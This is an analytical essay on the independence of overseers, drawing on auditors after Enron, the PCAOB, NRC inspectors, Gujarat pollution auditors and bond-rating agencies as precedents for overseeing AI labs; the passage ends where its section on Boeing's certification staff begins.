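# Independent appointment of overseers: auditors, inspectors general, nuclear inspectors and bank risk officers as precedents for AI labs

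## What makes an overseer's appointment independent

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to check another's conduct and report on it. Company auditors, inspectors general in US federal agencies, government inspectors at nuclear plants and chief risk officers at banks are all overseers. Lawmakers or regulators have written rules for each about who fills the post or how its holder reports, because these arrangements can influence the outcome of a check before it begins.

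A manager can get lenient reports without asking for them if the manager hires the department's inspector, sets the inspector's salary and can end the contract. The manager can pass over candidates known for being strict. The inspector who gets the job knows who decides on next year's contract, and can settle doubtful cases in the manager's favour without anyone mentioning it. If the inspector turns out to be strict, the manager lets the contract lapse and hires someone else. After a few rounds, the post is held by a mild inspector who may be sincere in every judgement, and the correspondence contains no improper instructions.

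Taking the power to appoint an overseer away from the company, agency or plant under scrutiny, and from its managers, removes one way they can influence the overseer but leaves others. An inspector whom a minister appoints may still depend on the plant for documents, and perhaps for a future job.

### The levers

Seven levers decide how far an overseer can afford to displease someone. Each can serve as a means of pressure.

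- Selection: whoever holds the appointing power can pick a candidate who is friendly or out of their depth.
- Removal: the prospect of dismissal, even if nobody mentions it, makes an unwelcome finding costly to the person who writes it. Removal protection is a rule that limits who may dismiss an overseer, for what reasons or by what procedure.
- Pay and budget: a paymaster can reward mildness with a raise, or leave a severe overseer in post with too few staff to find anything.
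- Length of term: an overseer on a short, renewable term has to please whoever decides on renewal.
- Reporting line, meaning the person or body to whom an overseer answers and delivers findings: a superior who sees the findings first can soften or delay them.
- Access to information: the overseen body can starve an inquiry by handing over documents late or in part.
- Later employment: an overseer who hopes for a job with the overseen body has a reason not to offend it.

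Some of the fullest evidence on these pressures comes from supreme audit institutions, the national offices that audit governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and IDI, a body that supports state auditors, interviewed many of them for *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026). Several heads of these offices said that the authorities who appoint them may tacitly expect loyalty afterwards. Interviewees also agreed that the hope of reappointment creates a similar sense of obligation. Where the grounds for dismissal are vague, politicians can hint at removal without starting a procedure. To limit these pressures, New Zealand gives its Auditor-General a single, non-renewable seven-year term and protections modelled on those of senior judges. The European Court of Auditors staggers the six-year terms of its 27 members so that the seats are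 not all filled at the same political moment.

Audit institutions report interference in their budgets more often than direct interference in their work. In a 2023 survey of 166 audit institutions cited by OECD/IDI, 44% reported interference in their budget process, while 10% of heads reported undue interference in their work. About 74% had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which is part of the government they audit. Fewer than half had full access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017. Most of these figures reflect the auditors' own view of how governments treat them, though whether a budget goes through the finance ministry is a matter of record.

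Regulators of industry show similar gaps. An OECD survey found that 88% of the regulators it covered were funded one year at a time, and that over half did not restrict the jobs their professional staff, who do the daily checking, held before or took afterwards. By contrast, an agency's leaders commonly face cooling-off periods, which keep them out of industry jobs for a time after they leave, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022).

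Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, found no feature common to all the US agencies regarded as independent, and concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum. They searched agencies' founding statutes for removal protection, which American lawyers had long treated as the mark of independence, and for six other features: fixed tenure, a board of several members, partisan balance on that board, and authority over litigation, over adjudication, and over budgets and dealings with Congress. Their list omits employment after leaving the agency because they were concerned with distance from the President. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow asked in 2010 what protects an agency from interest groups. According to Jotwell's summary, she found the traditional protections useful but often insufficient, and put more weight on guaranteed funding, limits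 on moves between agency and industry, and an agency's ability to gather and publish information for itself.

An overseer's independence depends only partly on written rules. When OECD/IDI asked 50 audit institutions what strengthened their independence, 58% of the factors they named were informal, such as working relationships and professional norms. But legal factors were the most common among those that interfered with it, at 57%. These figures reflect perceptions, and respondents may not think of a rule that works without drawing attention. Still, they fit an observation in The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body.

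### Appointment, judgement and the power to stop

An overseer can be independent in more than one sense. Independence of appointment means that someone outside the overseen body appoints the overseer. Independence of judgement means that the overseer reaches conclusions without bending them to anyone's wishes. The power to stop something is separate from both, since it concerns what happens after the overseer has reached a conclusion. An overseer can have any one of these three without the other two.

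State auditors usually cannot stop a government from acting. Their international organisation, INTOSAI, set out the accepted standards in two texts from 1977 and 2007, published together as *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration*. Under these standards, the head of an audit institution should serve a long, fixed term and be appointed and removed through a process that ensures independence from the executive. But the government is not subordinate to the auditors and remains solely responsible for what it does. Unless the auditors' findings have the force of a court judgment, they can only take them to the authority that can act.

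An overseer who approves a decision becomes a party to it, and may later have an interest in defending it. INTOSAI's standards therefore keep auditors out of the management of the bodies they audit. Auditors in some countries examine spending before it happens. INTOSAI grants that this can prevent damage, but warns that it creates too much work and blurs responsibility.

Internal auditors work inside a government department and are subordinate to its head. INTOSAI asks only that they be independent "as far as possible" in how they work and are organised. Many may report honestly on the person who hired them, but that depends heavily on their character. When they report no problems, an outsider has little means of telling whether they found none or were afraid to report them.

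An overseer can also have the power to stop work without being independent. A factory's safety manager may have written authority to shut down a production line, while the director whose targets depend on that line controls the manager's job, bonus and next promotion. The manager has more formal power than any state auditor but may not use it for years.

Political scientists have measured some of these things separately. Selin (2015) collected data on 50 structural features of 321 US federal agencies and used a statistical model to estimate each agency's independence on two scales. One measures limits on the appointment of key decision makers, and the other measures limits on political review of the agency's policies. A single score would hide cases where a President can freely choose an agency's leaders but the White House cannot easily reverse its decisions.

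### Four American precedents

The four precedents differ first in who appoints the overseer. At a company listed on a US stock exchange, a committee of the board appoints the external auditor, the outside firm that examines the company's accounts. The President, with the Senate's consent, appoints inspectors general, who head audit and investigation offices inside federal agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear plants, employs the resident inspectors who work at them full-time. A bank's own board and chief executive appoint its chief risk officer, the executive who measures and limits the risks that the business units take.

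| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor | Audit committee of independent directors | The company, on terms the committee sets | The audit committee |
| Inspector general | The President, with the Senate's consent | The federal government | The President, after notice to Congress |
| Resident inspector | The NRC | The NRC | The NRC |
| Chief risk officer | The bank's board and chief executive | The bank | The bank's board and chief executive |

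Of these overseers, only nuclear inspectors have an employer wholly outside the body they oversee. A company's audit committee is part of its own board. *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, bars committee members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company. This helps separate the committee from the company's managers, but not from the company itself. The company still pays the auditor, but its managers no longer choose the auditor or set the fee.

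The President, who appoints inspectors general, is above the agencies they check but heads the same executive branch. *5 U.S.C. § 403 (Appointments)* requires the President to choose them without regard to political affiliation. Congressional Research Service (2025) places their protection from removal between removal without limits and removal only for cause. The President may dismiss an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice. Since a 2022 change in the law, that notice must include a "substantive rationale" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024).

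Banks appoint their own risk officers, but regulators set rules for the officers' reporting lines and pay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, the board committee that supervises risk management. The officer's pay must also be consistent with providing an objective assessment of the bank's risks.

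### Capture, and the cost of distance

Even overseers whom outsiders choose, pay and protect can drift towards the interests or outlook of the body they oversee. This is called capture. The idea owes much to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

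The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 volume on the subject. They count regulation as captured only if it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". In ProMarket, Carpenter gives a looser definition that leaves out intent, and concedes that the public interest is hard to define.

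Whether capture has to be intentional matters a good deal for overseers who work close to the people they check. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's worldview so fully that they believe advancing its agenda best serves the public. This can happen without anyone offering them a bribe or a job. Neither a rule on later employment nor protection from removal would do anything to prevent it.

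Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter define by comparing a regulation's net benefit with η, the smallest net benefit that would justify having it. Let B be the regulation's benefits, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. Capture is strong when B − K − C < η, and weak otherwise. If benefits are 100, costs are 60 and η is zero, a loss of 30 leaves a net benefit of 10, so the regulation is still worth keeping, while a loss of 50 leaves a net harm of 10. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, the sensible response to a partly captured overseer is usually to repair it, and to abolish it only when capture is strong.

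The most natural remedy is to keep overseers at a distance from the people they oversee. INTOSAI tells audit institutions to keep their staff from growing too close to the entities they audit. But an overseer at a distance knows less, and the people who know most about a bank or a reactor are generally those who run it. The NRC tries to get both distance and knowledge. Its inspectors work at the plant every day and typically live nearby, so they know it better than any visitor could. The agency also discourages them from social activities in which plant employees take part, and lets none of them stay at one plant for more than seven years. This limit brings in an inspector with a fresh view of the plant, but loses the familiarity the previous one had built up.

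The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose argument Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in technically difficult fields, regulators who want only the public good may still favour an industry because they rely on its firms for specialised information. This looks just like capture from outside, but it needs a different remedy. Dividing oversight among several agencies makes collusion with any one of them less useful, but it may also leave each agency with less expertise and more need of the industry's help. McCarty proposes that agencies build careers and training for their key staff that depend less on the industry, which is slow and presumably expensive.

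An overseer can also be independent of politicians but not of the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Poole (2015) credit independent regulators with deeper expertise and more durable decisions, but list weaker public accountability and a risk of capture among the drawbacks. If industry captures an agency that politicians cannot easily influence, fewer people are able to correct it. Datla and Revesz note that it was clear by the 1960s that independent agencies suffered from capture much as executive agencies did.

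So we learn little from an overseer being called "independent". For each of the four precedents, the question is which arrangements made the overseer independent, and whether the same arrangements exist at an AI lab. A board committee could appoint a lab's head of safety while the executives under scrutiny still control that person's budget, staff and access to documents.

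## Company auditors chosen by independent directors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A public company's managers prepare its accounts and gain from flattering figures. Poor results can cost them their jobs, and their pay often depends on an earnings target (McGrane 2009, *The Audit Committee*). US securities law therefore requires an external auditor to give an opinion on the accounts. Before 2002, the law mostly left managers free to choose the auditor, agree its fee and buy other services from it.

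Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its external auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. A U.S. Senate report on Enron's board found that the company paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including about $27 million for consulting and about $25 million for the audit. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the combination an "integrated audit".

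Some of Andersen's consulting dealt with partnerships that Enron's own staff ran. The partnerships bought assets from Enron, and these sales took debt and weak investments off its balance sheet and made its earnings look better. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals alone. Its auditors were therefore checking arrangements that their colleagues had helped to design.

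Enron's audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year and never found a problem. But its members dealt with Andersen almost entirely at board meetings, and none of those the Senate staff interviewed had ever phoned the firm.

Andersen's own staff discussed their doubts about Enron at a meeting in February 2001, according to Fox News (2015), but they estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and decided they could manage the risks. In March, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his oversight role on the Enron account at Enron's request. Enron's directors later said they had known nothing about it. Enron's managers could get rid of an awkward overseer without dismissing the firm or the audit committee hearing of it.

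At a Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the committee for more than ten years, whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management. He said no and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

### What the 2002 Act changed

Audit committees were already common when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, although McGrane notes that no statute had required companies in general to have one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had encouraged them since 1940, after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, and the New York Stock Exchange began to require them in the late 1970s.

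Section 301 of the Act required the SEC to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee does not meet certain standards. A company that leaves its managers in charge of the auditor therefore risks being delisted. The SEC set out the standards in Rule 10A-3, which it adopted in 2003.

The ban on consulting and advisory fees means the company can pay committee members only for serving as directors. The SEC refused to make an exception for very small fees. Its rule also covers payments to a member's spouse, or to a law firm, investment bank or consultancy in which the member is a partner. Members may not be "affiliated" with the company, which roughly means controlling it or being under its control.

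These restrictions would have excluded some Enron directors with ties to the company, but probably not others. Enron paid one director, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting in 2000, and another, Lord Wakeham, $72,000. Rule 10A-3 would have kept both men off the audit committee. It would probably have allowed two directors who had each served as president of a cancer centre to which Enron and its chairman had given nearly $600,000 in five years. It would probably also have allowed a director who sat on the board of a company that sold oilfield equipment to Enron's subsidiaries. The SEC left ties like these to the exchanges' own listing rules.

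A newly listed company can phase in an independent audit committee, because its early directors are often investors and insiders. The committee needs one independent member when the company lists, an independent majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year.

The committee hires, pays and dismisses the auditor, and must also oversee the auditor's work. The auditor reports to the committee, which must resolve any disagreement between the auditor and managers over financial reporting. The SEC reasoned that an auditor who sees managers as its employer may have too little incentive to raise concerns.

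The company must pay for the auditor, outside advisers such as lawyers, and the committee's own running costs, in whatever amounts the committee thinks appropriate. Most commenters on the draft rule opposed a cap on these sums, and the SEC did not set one. It feared that a committee would be less willing to disagree with managers if it had to ask them for money.

Even a well-funded committee depends on what managers and auditors tell it. The rule therefore requires each committee to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. Section 407 of the Act also requires a company to disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if not, to explain why. McGrane thinks this in practice obliges every public company to have one.

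The rule does not cover a company's internal auditors. The SEC considered putting them under the committee too, but most commenters opposed it.

Other sections of the Act deal with ties that could influence an auditor whoever does the hiring:

- Section 201 bars a firm from selling certain services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. The audit committee must approve in advance most other services that the firm sells to the company, such as tax advice.
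- Section 203 requires the partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to hand over to someone else after five years. The firm itself can keep the same client for decades.
- Section 206 sets a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

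Committee members also gained personal reasons to want a strict audit. Enron's directors paid about $13 million from their own pockets to settle a shareholders' lawsuit, and directors of WorldCom, a telephone company that had also falsified its accounts, paid nearly $18 million. Before then, insurance had almost always protected directors from such costs. McGrane reports that the time members spend on audit committee work rose by more than half.

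The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that existing research gave little support to the requirement for fully independent audit committees or to the ban on non-audit services. This is a serious objection, but most of that research compared companies that had chosen their own arrangements before the Act, so it could not show what would happen once every committee had the legal power to hire and dismiss the auditor.

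### Who really picks the auditor

A committee can hold the appointing power on paper and still approve whichever firm the finance chief prefers. To find out what happens in practice, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 audit managers and partners for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The interviewees came from three of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). The researchers held the interviews in 2006 and could compare them with a similar set from 1999–2000.

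The auditors said that many committees had treated oversight as a formality before the Act. Now committees asked hard questions and met the auditors more than six times a year on average, up from two or three. But the auditors still described management as the main influence on whether they were hired or dismissed. Some thought that chief executives had become more involved since the Act because they had realised how much an audit could affect the business.

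About half of the auditors said that talking to the audit committee did not help to resolve disagreements with managers. Managers and auditors often settled a disagreement before taking it to the committee. This spares the committee many small questions, but it also lets them settle important ones before any independent director hears of them.

Arnold Wright, one of the researchers, attributed management's influence to its day-to-day work with the auditors. Committee members don't have that contact, so they tend to trust the managers' judgement of the auditors. If he is right, stricter tests of independence would do little to help, because the committee would still know less about the auditors than management does.

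Directors gave a more favourable account. Cohen, Hayes and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of SOX Regulation* (2013), interviewed 22 experienced directors of US companies, who thought the Act had improved the audit committee's monitoring and credited its requirements for financial expertise and internal controls. They disagreed about how far the committee should go in settling accounting disputes, because they read the law differently. Directors have some reason to speak well of their own diligence, while auditors have less reason to exaggerate management's influence, since it reflects badly on their independence.

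More recent interviews suggest that the gap between formal and practical power persists. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarises interviews with 21 Big Four partners averaging almost 27 years' experience. The partners found audit committees more diligent and capable than in the past, and often talked informally with their chairs. But they still thought the chief executive or chief financial officer often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor. Auditors typically settled contentious accounting questions with managers before those questions reached the committee.

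Auditors must now describe in their public reports the matters that required their most difficult judgements. The partners also said that some committees sided with the company and pressed them to limit the wording of these descriptions to protect sensitive information. A committee that is independent of the managers may still share their wish to keep something about the company quiet.

In a 2014 article, Matthew Beck and Elaine Mauldin studied audit fees during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when companies were pressing their auditors to charge less. They used length of service as a rough measure of power. Fees fell more at companies with long-serving finance chiefs and less at companies with long-serving audit committee members. This does not prove that finance chiefs set the fees, because length of service may be related to other differences between companies. But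 it fits what the auditors said in interviews, and it suggests that the rule's effect depends partly on the people involved.

The interview studies are small and concentrate on the largest firms, but they consistently suggest that the Act gave committees something closer to a veto than a free choice. Managers generally propose an auditor, and the committee can refuse. This veto is still useful because an auditor in a dispute with managers can now appeal to the committee, and a finance chief who wants to replace a strict firm has to persuade directors who may be liable if the accounts turn out to be false.

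### Inspecting the auditors

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that oversees auditors. It inspects accounting firms and can discipline them. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and broker-dealers, so the accounting firms it inspects do not control its budget.

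The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. It must publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits public companies. No other US regulator that carries out inspections has this duty, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

This arrangement protects the PCAOB better from accounting firms than from politicians. Congress allowed the SEC to remove board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The SEC can now remove members at will.

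In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. That July, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, as chairman, along with three other new members (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). George Botic, who had been acting chair, was the only member to stay on.

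The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9%, to $362 million, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*. The Canadian Accountant reported that board members' salaries fell by roughly half, staff numbers by about 5% and the levy by 18.4%, to $306 million.

Enforcement had already slowed in 2025, when the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB had completed most of the 37 actions before Williams left.

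Over the same period, the PCAOB's inspectors found far fewer faults in audits. Their most closely watched measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct. The figures below come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The 2025 inspections covered parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

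| Firms inspected | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates do not describe the average audit, because inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and only some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. The rise from 2020 to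 2022 may reflect worse audits or stricter inspectors.

The same doubt applies to the fall in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculated that if the Big Four had kept improving at their recent pace, their rate would have been between 14% and 17%, about twice the 8% that the PCAOB reported. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The blog puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's drop at 1 in 14,000, but a change in which audits the inspectors picked could still have lowered the rate without any change in the auditors' work.

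The blog also found it odd that the four firms' reports carried dates from May to July in 2026, when all four had carried the same date the year before. A firm can challenge draft findings before the PCAOB's board and then ask the SEC to review the final ones, both in private. The blog suspects that the board dropped findings its staff had proposed, but concedes that this is speculation.

Favours to the Big Four could not explain the whole pattern, because rates also fell steeply at smaller American firms. More lenient inspections of all firms might explain it, and so might better audits. The Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own association, credits better audits. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) describes the falling rates as a sign of meaningful progress, but warns against treating them as a full assessment of a firm. Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was still trying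 to identify the causes.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' replies confidential. An audit committee may be able to learn more, because the PCAOB allows firms to discuss their draft findings with clients' committees. The committee could ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the published report, and why.

Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Inspectors might then find weak audits sooner and have time to examine more of them, but they would also depend more on the firms they inspect when choosing what to examine.

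### The company still pays

The company still pays the auditor, so an audit firm that reports bad news can lose the client's fees. The audit committee decides whether to keep the firm, but its members may also suffer if a harsh audit report lowers the share price.

Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that an accounting firm depends on its reputation, so a firm with thousands of clients would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by pleasing one of them. Andersen's clients did leave after Enron's collapse, and the firm fell apart within a year, but the prospect of such a loss had not made it strict. The whole firm shares the damage to its reputation, while the partner in charge of a large account may owe much of their income and standing to keeping it. That partner can have good reason to take a risk that is bad for the firm.

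A second defence is that the alternatives also have faults. The directors know what expertise their company's audit needs, and they have some reason to keep the cost down. A public agency that assigned auditors to companies might know less and care less about the price. It would also be open to political pressure, and the PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly a new government can change an agency's leaders and budget. Still, commenters on Rule 10A-3 told the SEC that governments select the auditor for some foreign companies, and that in some places only a court can remove one.

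Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed a private alternative after Enron's collapse. A company would buy insurance that covers shareholders' losses from misstatements in its accounts. The insurer would assess the risk, then choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the amount of coverage and the premium, so investors could see how far an insurer trusted its accounts.

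The insurer would want a strict audit because it would have to pay for whatever the auditor missed. If a more thorough audit cost an extra $2 million and lowered the chance of a $500 million claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer would expect to save $5 million in claims, so the better audit would be worth buying. A finance chief who hoped to hide a weak year would see the same audit as a cost and a threat.

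Ronen's plan also has problems. An insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its cover, and the largest frauds can cost shareholders more than any insurer would agree to pay. After a scandal, the insurer would have a reason to argue that the accounts had been sound or that the policy did not cover the fault. The company would also still choose its insurer, though an insurer that won business by being lenient would have to pay more claims.

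The insurance plan is still a proposal, so its effect on company audits is unknown. But researchers have tested a similar change on auditors who check factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

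## What happens when the checked party no longer picks or pays the checker

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In 2009, a team of economists and the state's environmental regulator began a two-year experiment in which half of the factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how this affected the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

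### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a plant had to hire a certified audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and it allowed the regulator to disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. This limit is stricter than the American rule for company auditors, which requires a change of partner but lets the firm stay.

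These safeguards seem to have achieved little, judging by the price of an audit. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower prices, auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports, but it lost the case.

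The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
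- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically within two weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, then dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks, and a negative score meant the auditor had understated the pollution. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

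Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked control plants without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting came from readings of suspended particles in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the limit, and 73% of all readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit.

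The back-checks found only 19% of readings in the band just under the limit and 59% above the limit, so the auditors must have invented many of their figures. The bunching in their reports would not prove this on its own, because it could have other causes. A plant that wants to spend as little as possible on filters will aim to finish just under the limit. Industry might also have persuaded the regulator to set a limit most plants could just meet, which would be a form of capture. In either case, though, the back-checks would have found the true readings bunched in the same band.

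An auditor who invents a reading can choose any number, but the researchers suggest that one slightly below the limit attracts less attention than one showing a very clean plant. Inventing a borderline figure is also cheaper than taking and documenting a proper sample. The back-checks found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors probably made up figures even for plants that were well below the limit.

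Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at control plants met the legal standard, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%, but auditors working under them still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. Neither better auditors joining the scheme nor a general change in a firm's income or character can explain this difference.

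Pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, where readings about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

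The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Plants slightly over the limit probably made few reductions because an honest report was unlikely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

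### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the new rules together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. They had too few plants to test each rule separately, and they doubted that some of the rules would work alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if the fee were fixed. Without back-checks, a randomly assigned auditor could skip the tests, keep the fee and accept a bribe.

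Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, their reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that accuracy pay added to the effect of the other three parts, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because other things may have changed that year.

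Back-checks may also improve audits on their own. When the colleges began checking control plants, which still chose and paid their auditors, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at those plants. The researchers treat this result as tentative, but it is the study's only evidence on the effect of back-checks without independent appointment.

The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that new forms of collusion, such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them, may take more than two years to appear. They doubt that annual random assignment would suit company accounts, because a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

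### Bond ratings after 1974

In the second case, the change went in the opposite direction, and the checked party began to pay the checker. A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors once paid the agencies that produce these ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds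 throughout.

S&P raised its ratings by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, such as those with weaker credit. If S&P had become more generous in general, its ratings should have risen for other bonds too.

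A higher rating can still be accurate, because an issuer that pays an agency may also share private information with it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch to issuer pay, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits.

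This objection is strong because it is based on comparing the ratings with what happened to the companies. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found does not rule it out, since private information may be most useful for weaker borrowers, which also had the most to gain from a flattering grade. Both effects could also be real, since an agency might learn more about its clients and still round up their ratings in doubtful cases.

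Investors who pay for credit ratings can also gain from lenient ones, even though they are not the party being rated. Some must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they want bonds with both a high yield and a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. The central fund in Gujarat, by contrast, gained nothing from a plant appearing clean.

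### Boeing's certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf.

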